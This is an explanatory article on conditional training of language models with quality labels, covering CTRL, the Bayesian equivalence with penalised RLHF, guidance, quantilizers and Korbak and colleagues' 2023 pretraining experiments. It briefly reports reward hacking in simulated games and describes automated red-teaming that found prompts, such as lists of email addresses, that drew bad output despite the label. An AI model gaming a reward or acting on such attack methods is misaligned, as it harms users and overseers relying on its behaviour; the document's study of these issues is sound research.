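# Conditional training of language models on reward or quality tokens

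## What is conditional training on a quality label?

Conditional training steers a language model by labelling the text it learns from. Before training, a program puts a short label in front of each passage, indicating where the passage came from or how well it scored on some test. The model then trains on the labelled text in the ordinary way. To get a certain kind of writing, a user puts the matching label in front of the request, and the model continues the text the way passages with that label usually continue. Different research groups have called these labels control codes, control tokens or reward tokens.

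Early uses of conditional training mostly controlled topic and style. When the label is a grade, the same method can produce text that is better by the standard of whoever defined the grade. Developers can use it alongside or instead of reinforcement learning, which they ordinarily use for that purpose. Unlike a topic label, a grade also raises the question of whether a model that always writes under the label "good" has aims of its own or only carries out the aims of the people who defined "good" and chose the label.

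### How a language model learns and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" can be a single token, but more often "learn" and "-ing" are separate tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The quick brown fox", for example, "jumps" should get the highest probability (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

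Training uses maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make real text as probable as possible. The training program minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the data. If the next token is "jumps" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true, polite or useful.

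A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. This process, called sampling, can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one the highest probability. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. The model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so sampling sometimes picks one of those. Lowering a setting called temperature makes this less common by concentrating the probability on the most likely tokens.

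Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a very large corpus, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. Fine-tuning then continues on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these examples are demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, paired with a courteous model reply. The objective is still next-token prediction, and only the data change.

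Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, such as a courteous reply over one that tells the student to plead busyness and leave the professor to deal with it. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the preferred one tends to score higher. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward model's score, so a reply that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more probable.

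A scorer is whatever program, classifier or person decides how good a passage is. A reward model is one kind of scorer, but others can be much cruder. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used three in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*: a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence is to be toxic, a detector that counts names, email addresses, card numbers and other personal details, and a style checker that counts violations of Python's layout rules.

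### Throwing text away, or marking it

The obvious way to use scores is to filter the data by choosing a threshold and deleting everything on the wrong side of it. How much data this removes depends heavily on the threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes three toxicity cut-offs applied to C4, a large collection of web pages. The loosest kept 85% of the documents, the next 57%, and the strictest 22%.

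Filtering by quality is still routine. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, researchers trained a scorer on 410,000 pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. They rounded the scores and kept only pages at 3 or above, according to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 196-billion-parameter model, describes running six scorers over the web data, sorting it into five tiers and discarding the bottom two.

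Korbak and colleagues object that deleting undesirable text wastes training data. They argue that good text is scarce, that removing much of the data makes a model less capable, and that less varied data can make it less robust and amplify social biases. They want to keep the undesirable text in the training data, with some signal, such as a label, that distinguishes it from the rest.

### The recipe

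Conditional training on a quality label takes four steps.

1. Score. A scorer gives every passage a number. The passage can be a whole document, a sentence or a line of code.
2. Label. The developers choose a threshold and place one label before each passage that reaches it, another before each passage that does not. They can also use several thresholds and a label for each band.
3. Train. The model learns to predict the next token on the labelled text. The low-scoring passages stay in.
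4. Generate. Whoever runs the model, the label setter, puts the chosen label in front of the prompt and samples as usual.

Suppose a scorer rates the sentences of a post on a cookery forum for civility, from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The three sentences score 0.98, 0.03 and 0.97. In training the model then meets this:

> GOOD Rinse the rice until the water runs clear. BAD Only an idiot would skip this step. GOOD Then simmer it for twelve minutes with the lid on.

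GOOD and BAD stand for two extra tokens that never occur in ordinary prose, so they are distinct from the English words. The second sentence follows BAD, so the model lowers its loss by shifting probability towards the ways rude sentences begin. After GOOD, it shifts probability away from those openings. The model learns both patterns, along with how to cook rice. At generation time, whoever sets the label supplies GOOD and asks how to cook rice.

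The form and placement of labels vary. Korbak and colleagues, who used just two such labels, found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a special token at random positions in text flagged as potentially unsafe and leaving all other text unmarked. Labels can also be ordinary words. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put "URL:" and the name of the website above each document.

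Developers must also choose whether to train the model to predict the label or only to read it. Gao and colleagues left the label out of the loss because including it slightly hurt performance in early tests. Huang and colleagues included it in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens and then removed it, hypothesizing that by then the model had learned to use the label and should be trained only to predict the text.

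### CTRL and its control codes

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace conditioning on explicit attributes back to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce applied it at a larger scale in CTRL. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but they believed it was the largest publicly released language model at the time. It was trained on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia in four languages, Project Gutenberg books, news, Amazon reviews, web pages and 45 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit).

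An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of x given a control code c:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

The code appears in every factor, including the first, where an ordinary model has no earlier text to go on. To train such a model, Keskar and colleagues cut their data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single domain such as Wikipedia or Books, and made the domain's code the first token of every sequence. They added other codes where they applied, often at the start of a document, without repeating them in every sequence.

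Almost all the codes came from information that already accompanied the text, so they needed no annotator. Posts from the subreddit r/nosleep got the code Horror, those from r/legaladvice got Legal, and those from r/keto got Diet. For web pages, the code was the page's address. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream under Horror and a satisfied customer's four-star review under Reviews. Given invented CNN addresses that differed only in the date, for a story about an American president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The researchers chose which samples to print, so these show what the codes could do but not how often they did it.

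Reviews could carry an extra code for the customer's star rating, from 1.0 to 5.0. Given 5.0, the model praised a hair product, and given 1.0, it complained about a flimsy phone case. The rating is an early quality label assigned by humans, but it grades the product and is a poor measure of the review's quality. A careful, accurate complaint can be labeled 1.0, and asking for 5.0 produces enthusiastic text that isn't necessarily better written. The Reddit data included the votes each post had received, which are closer to a grade of the text itself, but the listed codes for Reddit cover only titles and texts, not votes.

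One drawback of conditional training is that developers must choose the labels before training. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, granted that CTRL's results were of high quality, but noted that developers had to fix more than 50 codes in advance and then train a very large model around them. Their alternative left a trained model unchanged and used a small separate classifier to steer each sentence towards the desired attribute as the model wrote it. Castillo and colleagues also call this early commitment a major issue, since a developer who later wants to steer along another axis must restart training from scratch. They address it by starting with a very broad set of labels, 844 in their larger model, which they distilled from features found inside another language model.

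### Labels that describe and labels that judge

Labels such as "Wikipedia" and "Horror" record where a passage came from, and anyone can check them against the record. "Good" is a judgement that depends on a scorer, which somebody built to apply some standard, and on a threshold that somebody picked. With the Python style checker as scorer, a neatly formatted program that deletes the user's files is labelled "good", as is a polite falsehood when the scorer is a toxicity classifier.

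Training treats labels that describe a text and labels that judge it the same way, as tokens that help predict the tokens after them. Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using web addresses as the describing label and educational quality scores as the judging one. With either addresses or finely graded scores, the model matched after 60 billion tokens what unlabelled training reached after 100 billion. Quality scores in three coarse bands made no noticeable difference. In these runs, the fineness of the labels mattered, and judging labels had no special advantage.

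A describing label can serve the same purpose as a judging label. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's domain name in front of the text to be generated, toxic output fell several-fold compared with an ordinary model without any label. On a test of common-sense questions, the name of a trivia site gave a score 7.3 points higher than that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. No scorer had marked Wikipedia as better behaved than the rest of the web, but the experimenters knew it was and chose the label for that reason. With a describing label, people can therefore judge quality when they pick a source, whereas a judging label puts part of that judgement into the training data without stating the standard used.

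Conditional training does not push a model towards higher scores. Accurately predicting a BAD passage lowers the loss as much as accurately predicting a GOOD one, and the finished model can write either. Nobody would say that a model writing a ghost story under the label Horror wants to frighten people. But if a model always runs under GOOD, its replies consistently score high on some standard, and an observer who did not know about the label would probably say that the model was trying to do well. People say the same of models trained with RLHF, but that training did push towards higher scores.

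One reading, the transmitter view, is that such a model has no aims because whoever built the scorer sets the standard, whoever sets the label chooses GOOD, and the model passes both along. Keskar and colleagues wrote something similar about CTRL, that it has no notion of whether a cultural association is good or bad, right or wrong, and learns only which associations go with which domains. But CTRL's labels nearly all identified the source of a text. A model trained on millions of graded passages has had to learn, in some form, what separates high grades from low ones, and CTRL doesn't help us decide whether that is more than another correlation.

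## Why does predicting text under a "good" label yield better text?

The loss in conditional training rewards only accurate prediction. The method still yields good text because a scorer has already sorted the training data, so the model learns to predict highly rated text when given the "good" label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the size of the effect.

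### Counting the labelled passages

Suppose a cooking forum has 1,000 replies to people whose bread did not rise. Of these, 500 open helpfully ("Check that your yeast is alive"), 300 bluntly ("You probably rushed it") and 200 rudely ("Did you even read the recipe?"). A civility scorer labels each reply based on its full text. It labels 90% of the replies that open helpfully as GOOD, 60% of those that open bluntly, since these can become friendly or hostile, and 5% of those that open rudely. That gives 450, 180 and 10 GOOD replies, or 640 in total.

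The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Of the 640 replies that follow GOOD, 450 have the helpful opening, so a fully trained model gives that opening a probability of about 0.70 after GOOD.

| Opening | No label | Chance of GOOD | After GOOD | After BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Blunt | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
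| Rude | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

In symbols, for any text x:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here p(good) is the overall share of GOOD labels, 0.64. Because it is the same for every x, the formula is often shortened to p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes conditional training as directly approximating this distribution, where p(x) comes from ordinary internet text and p(good | x) comes from the scorer.

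Conditioning on the "good" label multiplies each opening's probability by its approval rate divided by the average approval rate. The helpful opening's probability rises by a factor of 0.90/0.64, or about 1.4, and the rude one's falls to about a thirteenth of what it was. The blunt opening's probability falls slightly, even though the scorer approves it more often than not, because its approval rate of 0.60 is below the average of 0.64.

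Conditioning on GOOD does not change the relative probability of two texts that the scorer approves equally often. If civil replies with right and wrong advice are equally common on the forum, and the scorer approves both equally often, they remain equally common after GOOD. Conditioning therefore improves the text by the scorer's standard. Other qualities improve only to the extent that they correlate with that standard in the data.

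### Reinforcement learning with a penalty has the same optimum

RLHF seems to work quite differently, since each update pushes the model towards higher scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if this were the only training objective, the best possible model would always write the same thing, because the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the single best-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse. It would be optimal even under a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, though nobody would want such a model. In practice, collapse makes writing less fluent and more repetitive, and they list cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

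Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new model π and an original model π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The KL divergence of the new model π from the original model π₀ is the average, over texts generated by π, of the logarithm of each text's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping π and π₀ generally gives a different number. In the bread example, the distribution after GOOD has a divergence of 0.18 from the distribution with no label, using natural logarithms.

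Training then maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where the penalty weight β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the original. Now let the reward be log p(good | x), the logarithm of the chance that the scorer approves the text, and let β be 1. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = Σ π(x) · log( π₀(x) · p(good | x) / π(x) )

By Bayes' rule, with π₀(x) as p(x), the product π₀(x) · p(good | x) equals p(good) · p(x | good). Substituting this in leaves

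J(π) = log p(good) − D( π ‖ p(x | good) )

No choice of π affects log p(good), so J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π is the distribution after GOOD. The bread example shows the trade-off in numbers:

| Model | Average reward | Divergence from original | J (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Always opens helpfully | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
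| Distribution after GOOD | −0.26 | 0.18 | −0.45 |

Always opening helpfully earns the best reward, but the penalty cancels nearly all the gain. The best value any model can reach is −0.45, the logarithm of 0.64.

For other rewards and weights, the best distribution is π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for general β and notes that researchers who treat control as statistical inference already knew the result. Any reward with an upper limit can therefore be turned into a label. Subtracting the maximum from every score puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, so it can be used as the probability that a text gets GOOD.

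### What the equivalence leaves open

The proof covers only the best possible model under each objective, not how training gets there or how close it comes. Conditional training and reinforcement learning have the same target, but reinforcement learning draws texts from the model itself and minimises D(π ‖ target), while conditional training uses existing texts and minimises D(target ‖ π).

Both divergences are zero when a model matches the target exactly, but real networks don't, and the two methods penalise the mismatch differently. A model that always opens helpfully has a divergence of only 0.35 from the GOOD distribution under reinforcement learning's measure. Under conditional training's measure, its divergence is infinite, because it gives zero probability to the blunt openings that make up 28% of the GOOD replies. Conditional training heavily penalises leaving out things that occur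 in good text, while reinforcement learning heavily penalises writing things that good text rarely contains. Korbak cites a 2023 comparison in which the two directions gave different trade-offs between alignment and diversity.

Reinforcement learning also rarely runs to its optimum. Korbak says that RLHF amounts to conditioning "in the limit", which he distinguishes from the stronger claim that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditioned models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that the KL penalty has much effect. Explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. They can yield more of the measured reward for the same drift, but no more of the true reward for which it is a proxy.

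The Bayesian account also does not yet explain why average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2022 argument, and note that the argument gives little help in choosing training settings.

They still think the Bayesian description is the better one. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise divergence from a target without maximising reward work well, and conclude that the divergence is responsible for the good results. This is a good argument about which objective produces fluent and varied text, but a much weaker one about whether training gives a model aims. Two networks may compute identical outputs differently, and the objective doesn't determine which computation a network learns. Korbak's thesis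 calls the inductive biases of these algorithms (the kinds of solution each tends to find) poorly understood, and suggests studying whether some of them encourage agentic behaviour. Because the ideal outputs of RLHF and labelling are the same, anyone who holds that only RLHF gives a model aims has to find the difference in the training process.

### Guidance: turning the label up

A label setter who wants a stronger effect can amplify it at generation time. Guidance compares the model's prediction with the label to its prediction without it, and exaggerates the difference:

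log p̂(x) = log p(x) + γ · ( log p(x | good) − log p(x) )

followed by rescaling. A setting of γ = 0 ignores the label and γ = 1 is ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals log p(good | x) minus a constant, so guidance samples in proportion to p(x) · p(good | x)^γ. With γ = 2, the three bread openings get probabilities of 0.79, 0.21 and 0.001. This matches the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/γ, so doubling γ has the same effect as halving the penalty. At γ = 10 the helpful opening has 99% of the probability, and the model is close to collapse again.

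The technique comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It is usually called classifier-free guidance because it needs no separately trained classifier. According to *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025), the condition is usually dropped at random during training so that the model learns to predict both with and without it. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied guidance to language models, using the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. It argues that language models can skip this step because they train on limited windows of text and so can already predict a continuation with or without the prompt.

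*GATS* (2024) used guidance on an agent that follows written instructions. The developers hid the instruction 2% of the time in training and ran the agent at a strength equivalent to γ = 1.5, which consistently improved its performance. These systems condition on a prompt or an instruction, but the algebra is the same for a quality label. Guidance also requires the unlabelled prediction. A developer can get it by leaving off a small share of the labels in training, or by averaging the predictions under the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. For the helpful opening, the average is 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.14, which recovers the original 0.50.

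In practice guidance works token by token, which makes it cruder than the formula for whole texts. If the scorer applies a fixed rule, p(good | x) is 1 or 0 for every finished reply. Raising it to a power changes nothing, so ideal guidance over whole replies would have no effect. Halfway through a reply, the outcome is still uncertain, and token-level guidance shifts probability away from openings that are more likely to lead to a failing reply. This is why the blunt opening falls from 0.28 to 0.21 in the example, even though the scorer rates the 180 approved replies that start bluntly as highly as the other approved replies. If the model has learned the label perfectly, this shift reduces variety without improving the score. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), which uses guidance in a text generator that predicts vectors instead of tokens, found the best results at guidance strengths between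 1.5 and 3, with higher settings giving more coherent but less diverse text.

Guidance can also make rare tokens far too likely. Say a token has a probability of 0.0001 without the label and 0.002 with it, while a common token goes from 0.5 to 0.6. At γ = 3, the rare token's probability rises to about 0.42, nearly level with the common one. A small error in the model's estimate of a tiny probability can therefore change what it writes. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) blocks any token that is too unlikely under ordinary prompting. This works well in practice, but guidance then loses its simple probabilistic interpretation.

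### A cap on how far the label can move the output

Without guidance, Bayes' rule limits the effect of a label. Suppose the developers label the top-scoring fraction q of passages GOOD, so that p(good) = q. No chance exceeds 1, so p(good | x) is at most 1, and

p(x | good) ≤ p(x) / q

If a developer labels the best 5% of passages GOOD, conditioning on that label makes no passage more than 20 times as likely as before, however high it scores. The developer could get the same distribution from a model trained without labels by generating passages until one scored high enough for the label, which would take 20 tries on average.

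Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a proposal for safer AI on this inequality in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the worry with a system told to make money on the stock market, which might crash the market in the process because nobody told it not to. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If ordinary actions cause some hidden harm on average, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times as large, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For a labelled language model, this means that if 1 forum reply in 10,000 contains dangerous advice that the scorer cannot detect, then at q = 5% at most 1 in 500 of the model's replies will.

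Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a quantilizer as an agent that imitates only the top-scoring demonstrations. A model that has perfectly learned a label for the top fraction q does the same. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on how much likelier any action may become, no strategy gets more of the stated reward than a quantilizer. Ordinary RLHF has no such built-in limit. At a penalty weight of 1, it multiplies a text's odds relative to another by about 22,000 if the text scores 10 points higher, and by about 485 million if it scores 20 points higher.

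The guarantee limits damage but does not promise improvement, and it assumes that the part of an action's value missing from the score can be very bad but has a limit on how good it can be. If a few ordinary actions have enormous hidden benefits, they can offset many harmful ones in the average, and picking the top-scoring slice may drop those few while keeping harmful ones. Carey tested the idea in three simulated games where the stated reward was a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including video pinball, the only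 game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

It also limits what the label can achieve. If one reply in a million contains a correct proof of some hard theorem, conditioning on a label given to 5% of replies raises that to one in 50,000 at best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar objection to weak optimisation in general. It accepts the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimisation than behaving as intended, but expects weak optimisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

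The cap is looser when each label covers a shorter passage. If 5% of documents are labelled GOOD, the label can make a document at most 20 times more likely. If instead each sentence has a 5% chance of being labelled GOOD, the factors multiply, so ten sentences can become up to 20¹⁰ times more likely (about 10 trillion, or 43 bits). Labelling by sentence or line, which Korbak and colleagues found worked better than labelling whole documents, therefore removes most of the protection. The relevant q is also the chance of GOOD at that point in the text, not the average over the corpus. In a thread full of insults, where only one sentence in 1,000 would be civil, GOOD can make a civil sentence up to 1,000 times more likely.

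According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. Guidance above γ = 1 removes the cap for single tokens, as with the rare token that went from 0.01% to 42%.

### Why not just delete the bad passages?

In the bread example, a simpler method is to delete the 360 replies labelled BAD and train an ordinary model on the remaining 640. The helpful opening will again make up 450 of the 640. With unlimited data and a network large enough to represent any distribution, this model would learn the same distribution over replies that a model trained with labels learns for GOOD.

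For sentences inside a document, filtering matches conditioning on the "good" label only if the filter leaves rejected sentences in place as context and skips them only when computing the loss. Otherwise the model learns from documents with missing sentences. In their 2023 pretraining experiments, Korbak and colleagues tested a coarser filter that dropped every document whose average score was below a threshold. This keeps rude sentences in mostly polite documents and loses polite sentences in mostly rude ones, so even with unlimited data, that filter and their sentence-level labels would produce different models.

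With finite data, labelling also lets the model train on more distinct text than filtering does. Korbak and colleagues trained on 3.32 billion tokens, and matched that count for the filtered model by repeating the surviving documents. A filter that kept only 5% of such a corpus would leave 166 million tokens, each seen 20 times, while the labelled model would see the whole corpus once. If the only forum reply to mention that very hot water kills yeast is rude, a model that sees it after BAD can still learn the fact and use it after GOOD. This benefit does not come from Bayes' rule. With unlimited data the GOOD passages would contain everything needed, so the advantage exists only because data are scarce and the network uses many of the same parameters under both labels.

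Sharing parameters can also make the model produce bad text under the GOOD label. Suppose training stops when the model has learned only half the effect of the label, measured in log-probabilities. After GOOD, the rude opening then has a probability of 6% instead of 2%. A filtered model cannot fail in this way, because it has seen only the rude openings that the scorer approved. Generating with γ = 2 restores the 2%, but only if the model has underlearned every label by the same amount. The benefit of training on bad passages and the amount of bad text produced under GOOD both depend on the model's size, the data and the threshold, so they have to be measured.

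## What happens when labels are present from the start of pretraining?

Korbak and colleagues measured both in 2023. They trained small language models from scratch on labelled text and compared them with models trained for just as long on plain text, on filtered text, or with three other methods that use a scorer. Conditional pretraining performed best overall, though not on every test. Later experiments have tried labels on models more than 60 times larger, with other scorers and for other purposes.

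### The 2023 experiment

All the models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the right amount for a model of that size by the scaling estimates of the time. For the toxicity and personal-information tasks, the researchers drew 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. For the third task, following Python's style guide, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

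A label preceded nearly every sentence or line of code, and the thresholds for GOOD were strict. A sentence was labeled BAD if it contained even one detected name or address, and a line of code if it contained even one style violation. In the toxicity task, a sentence was labeled GOOD only if the classifier gave it a probability of being toxic below about 0.06%, and about 5% of sentences qualified. Much harmless text was therefore labeled BAD, which affects what the model writes when conditioned on that label.

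The researchers left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, because this slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss on toxicity or the other target scores. They measured general ability on text written by GPT-3, which contains no labels. They guessed that a model trained only on labelled sentences predicts such text poorly, and that a few unlabelled sentences help.

To generate text, the researchers put GOOD before the first sentence. In the toxicity and personal-information tasks, they then prevented the model from generating either label, so a single GOOD had to influence up to 128 tokens. In the code task, the model could write GOOD before each new line, and they removed these labels afterwards.

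The baseline was ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Against it they set conditional training and four other objectives that use the scores:

- Filtering kept roughly the best quarter of documents, so the model saw each of them about four times.
- Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on sentences above the threshold. Below it, the loss on a token with probability p is −log(1 − p) times a chosen weight, which pushes the probability of that token down.
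- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's reward and β sets how much the reward matters.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the reward that the model itself predicts at that point in the text.

In the toxicity task, the reward was the negative of the probability of toxicity, and β was 1 for reward-weighted regression. This method therefore still trained the model on sentences that the classifier was certain were toxic, giving them a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for harmless sentences.

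### Less toxic text at a small cost

The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged their toxicity scores. The model with standard training averaged 0.0141 and the conditionally trained model 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The scores of the conditional and filtered models fell throughout training without clearly levelling off, so more data might have lowered them further.

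The same classifier labelled the training data and graded these samples. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is therefore good evidence that the model learned the classifier's standard, but weaker evidence that a person would find its text less offensive.

To see whether the labels made their models less capable, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3, then a leading model with 175 billion parameters, to each of their own models, using 4,096 texts written by GPT-3. For code, they used Codex, a 12-billion-parameter programming model, instead. A lower divergence should mean a more capable model, but the measure favours models trained on plain text, as GPT-3 was. For example, a model scores worse if it gives a low probability to something offensive that GPT-3 wrote.

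In the toxicity task, conditional training had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five objectives. It was also the only objective that no other objective beat on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering produced better code style than conditional training, but it reduced general ability more than any other objective did in the code and personal information tasks. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly and considerably reduced general ability. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but helped little in the other two tasks.

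As a second test of ability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE benchmark tasks that test language understanding rather than writing, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
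| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The averages vary by half a point to a point between repeated runs, so conditional and plain training score about the same here. A randomly initialized network scored 53.4, so in the toxicity task reward-weighted regression lost about three quarters of the gain from pretraining.

Code was the exception. Plain training beat the scorer-based objectives on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests to check the answers, except that filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than either regression method. Filtering moved the model furthest from Codex, yet it was the best of the five scorer-based objectives at producing working programs. I would give HumanEval more weight than divergence from Codex as a measure of ability, because developers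 care whether code runs rather than how closely it resembles Codex's.

Text under GOOD was also somewhat less varied than the plain model's, but none of the objectives came close to distribution collapse.

### Prompts that defeat the label

Unprompted samples show what a model writes when nobody is provoking it. Korbak and colleagues also automated red-teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that draw out bad behaviour. The search began with a pool of prompts, and each round had three steps:

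1. The model under test answered each new prompt 512 times, and the scorer averaged the answers.
2. A program picked four prompts from the pool, favouring those that had drawn the worst answers.
3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, read those four and wrote 20 more in the same vein, which joined the pool.

The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the search ten times for each model and task. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was still up to ten times lower than the plain model's. But scores rose from round to round for every objective, with no clear plateau after ten, so a longer search would probably have raised them further. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust objective on toxicity and the least robust on personal information.

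Results on the worst prompts were more mixed than the averages. On toxicity, answers to the most damaging prompts against each model averaged 0.96 for the plain model, nearly certain toxicity, and only 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 against 0.036. The prompts that caused this reversal were lists of five email addresses. In training, a sentence containing an email address was labeled BAD, so the conditional model had hardly ever seen GOOD followed by a row of addresses and had learned little about what should come next. The conditional model also had the worse maximum on code, 0.71 against 0.41, but there the scorer graded the prompt together with the answer, and the prompts themselves broke the style guide.

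### Labelling early or late

Developers usually pretrain on plain text and address preferences afterwards. To compare this with using labels from the start, Korbak and colleagues switched models from plain to labelled text after half or nine tenths of their training, leaving about 1.66 billion or 300 million labelled tokens respectively. Both amounts are large compared with the fine-tuning runs the researchers cite, which used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

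Labelling from the start of pretraining worked better than adding labels later. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for the final tenth. (The paper lists the last run as "3.3B tokens", but that is the length of the whole training run, and the design implies about 300 million.) The researchers describe early labelling as two to three times as effective as fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but the printed scores give a ratio of about 1.8. The gap was larger under red-teaming, where the model labelled from the start took ten rounds of attack to reach the personal-information score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

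Their explanation is the fresh start hypothesis, which holds that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. On this view, a model that has spent billions of tokens learning to write insults has to unlearn them, while a model trained with labels from the start never picks up the habit in its ordinary writing. They pointed to studies which found that it was hard to make language models forget their training data, and harder for larger models. But they said they had no strong evidence for the hypothesis. The new training in those studies did nothing to push the models to forget, whereas fine-tuning with labels does, and nobody knew whether forgetting would still be hard in that case.

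The comparison is also a weak test, because it can't separate the effect of labelling early from the effect of labelling more. The model labelled from the start saw 3.32 billion labelled tokens, twice as many as one fine-tuned model and about eleven times as many as the other, and the researchers themselves concluded that alignment depends on the quantity of feedback. A second confound is that fine-tuning with labels means adding two new tokens to an already trained model. This made scores visibly worse for the first 100 million tokens, which was a third of the 300-million-token run.

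"Forgetting" is also a poor description of what training with labels requires, because the model must still predict insults after BAD. Fine-tuning has to teach the model to use the label when predicting text. A model that has trained on 3 billion tokens without labels may be slow to learn this, for reasons that have little to do with insults.

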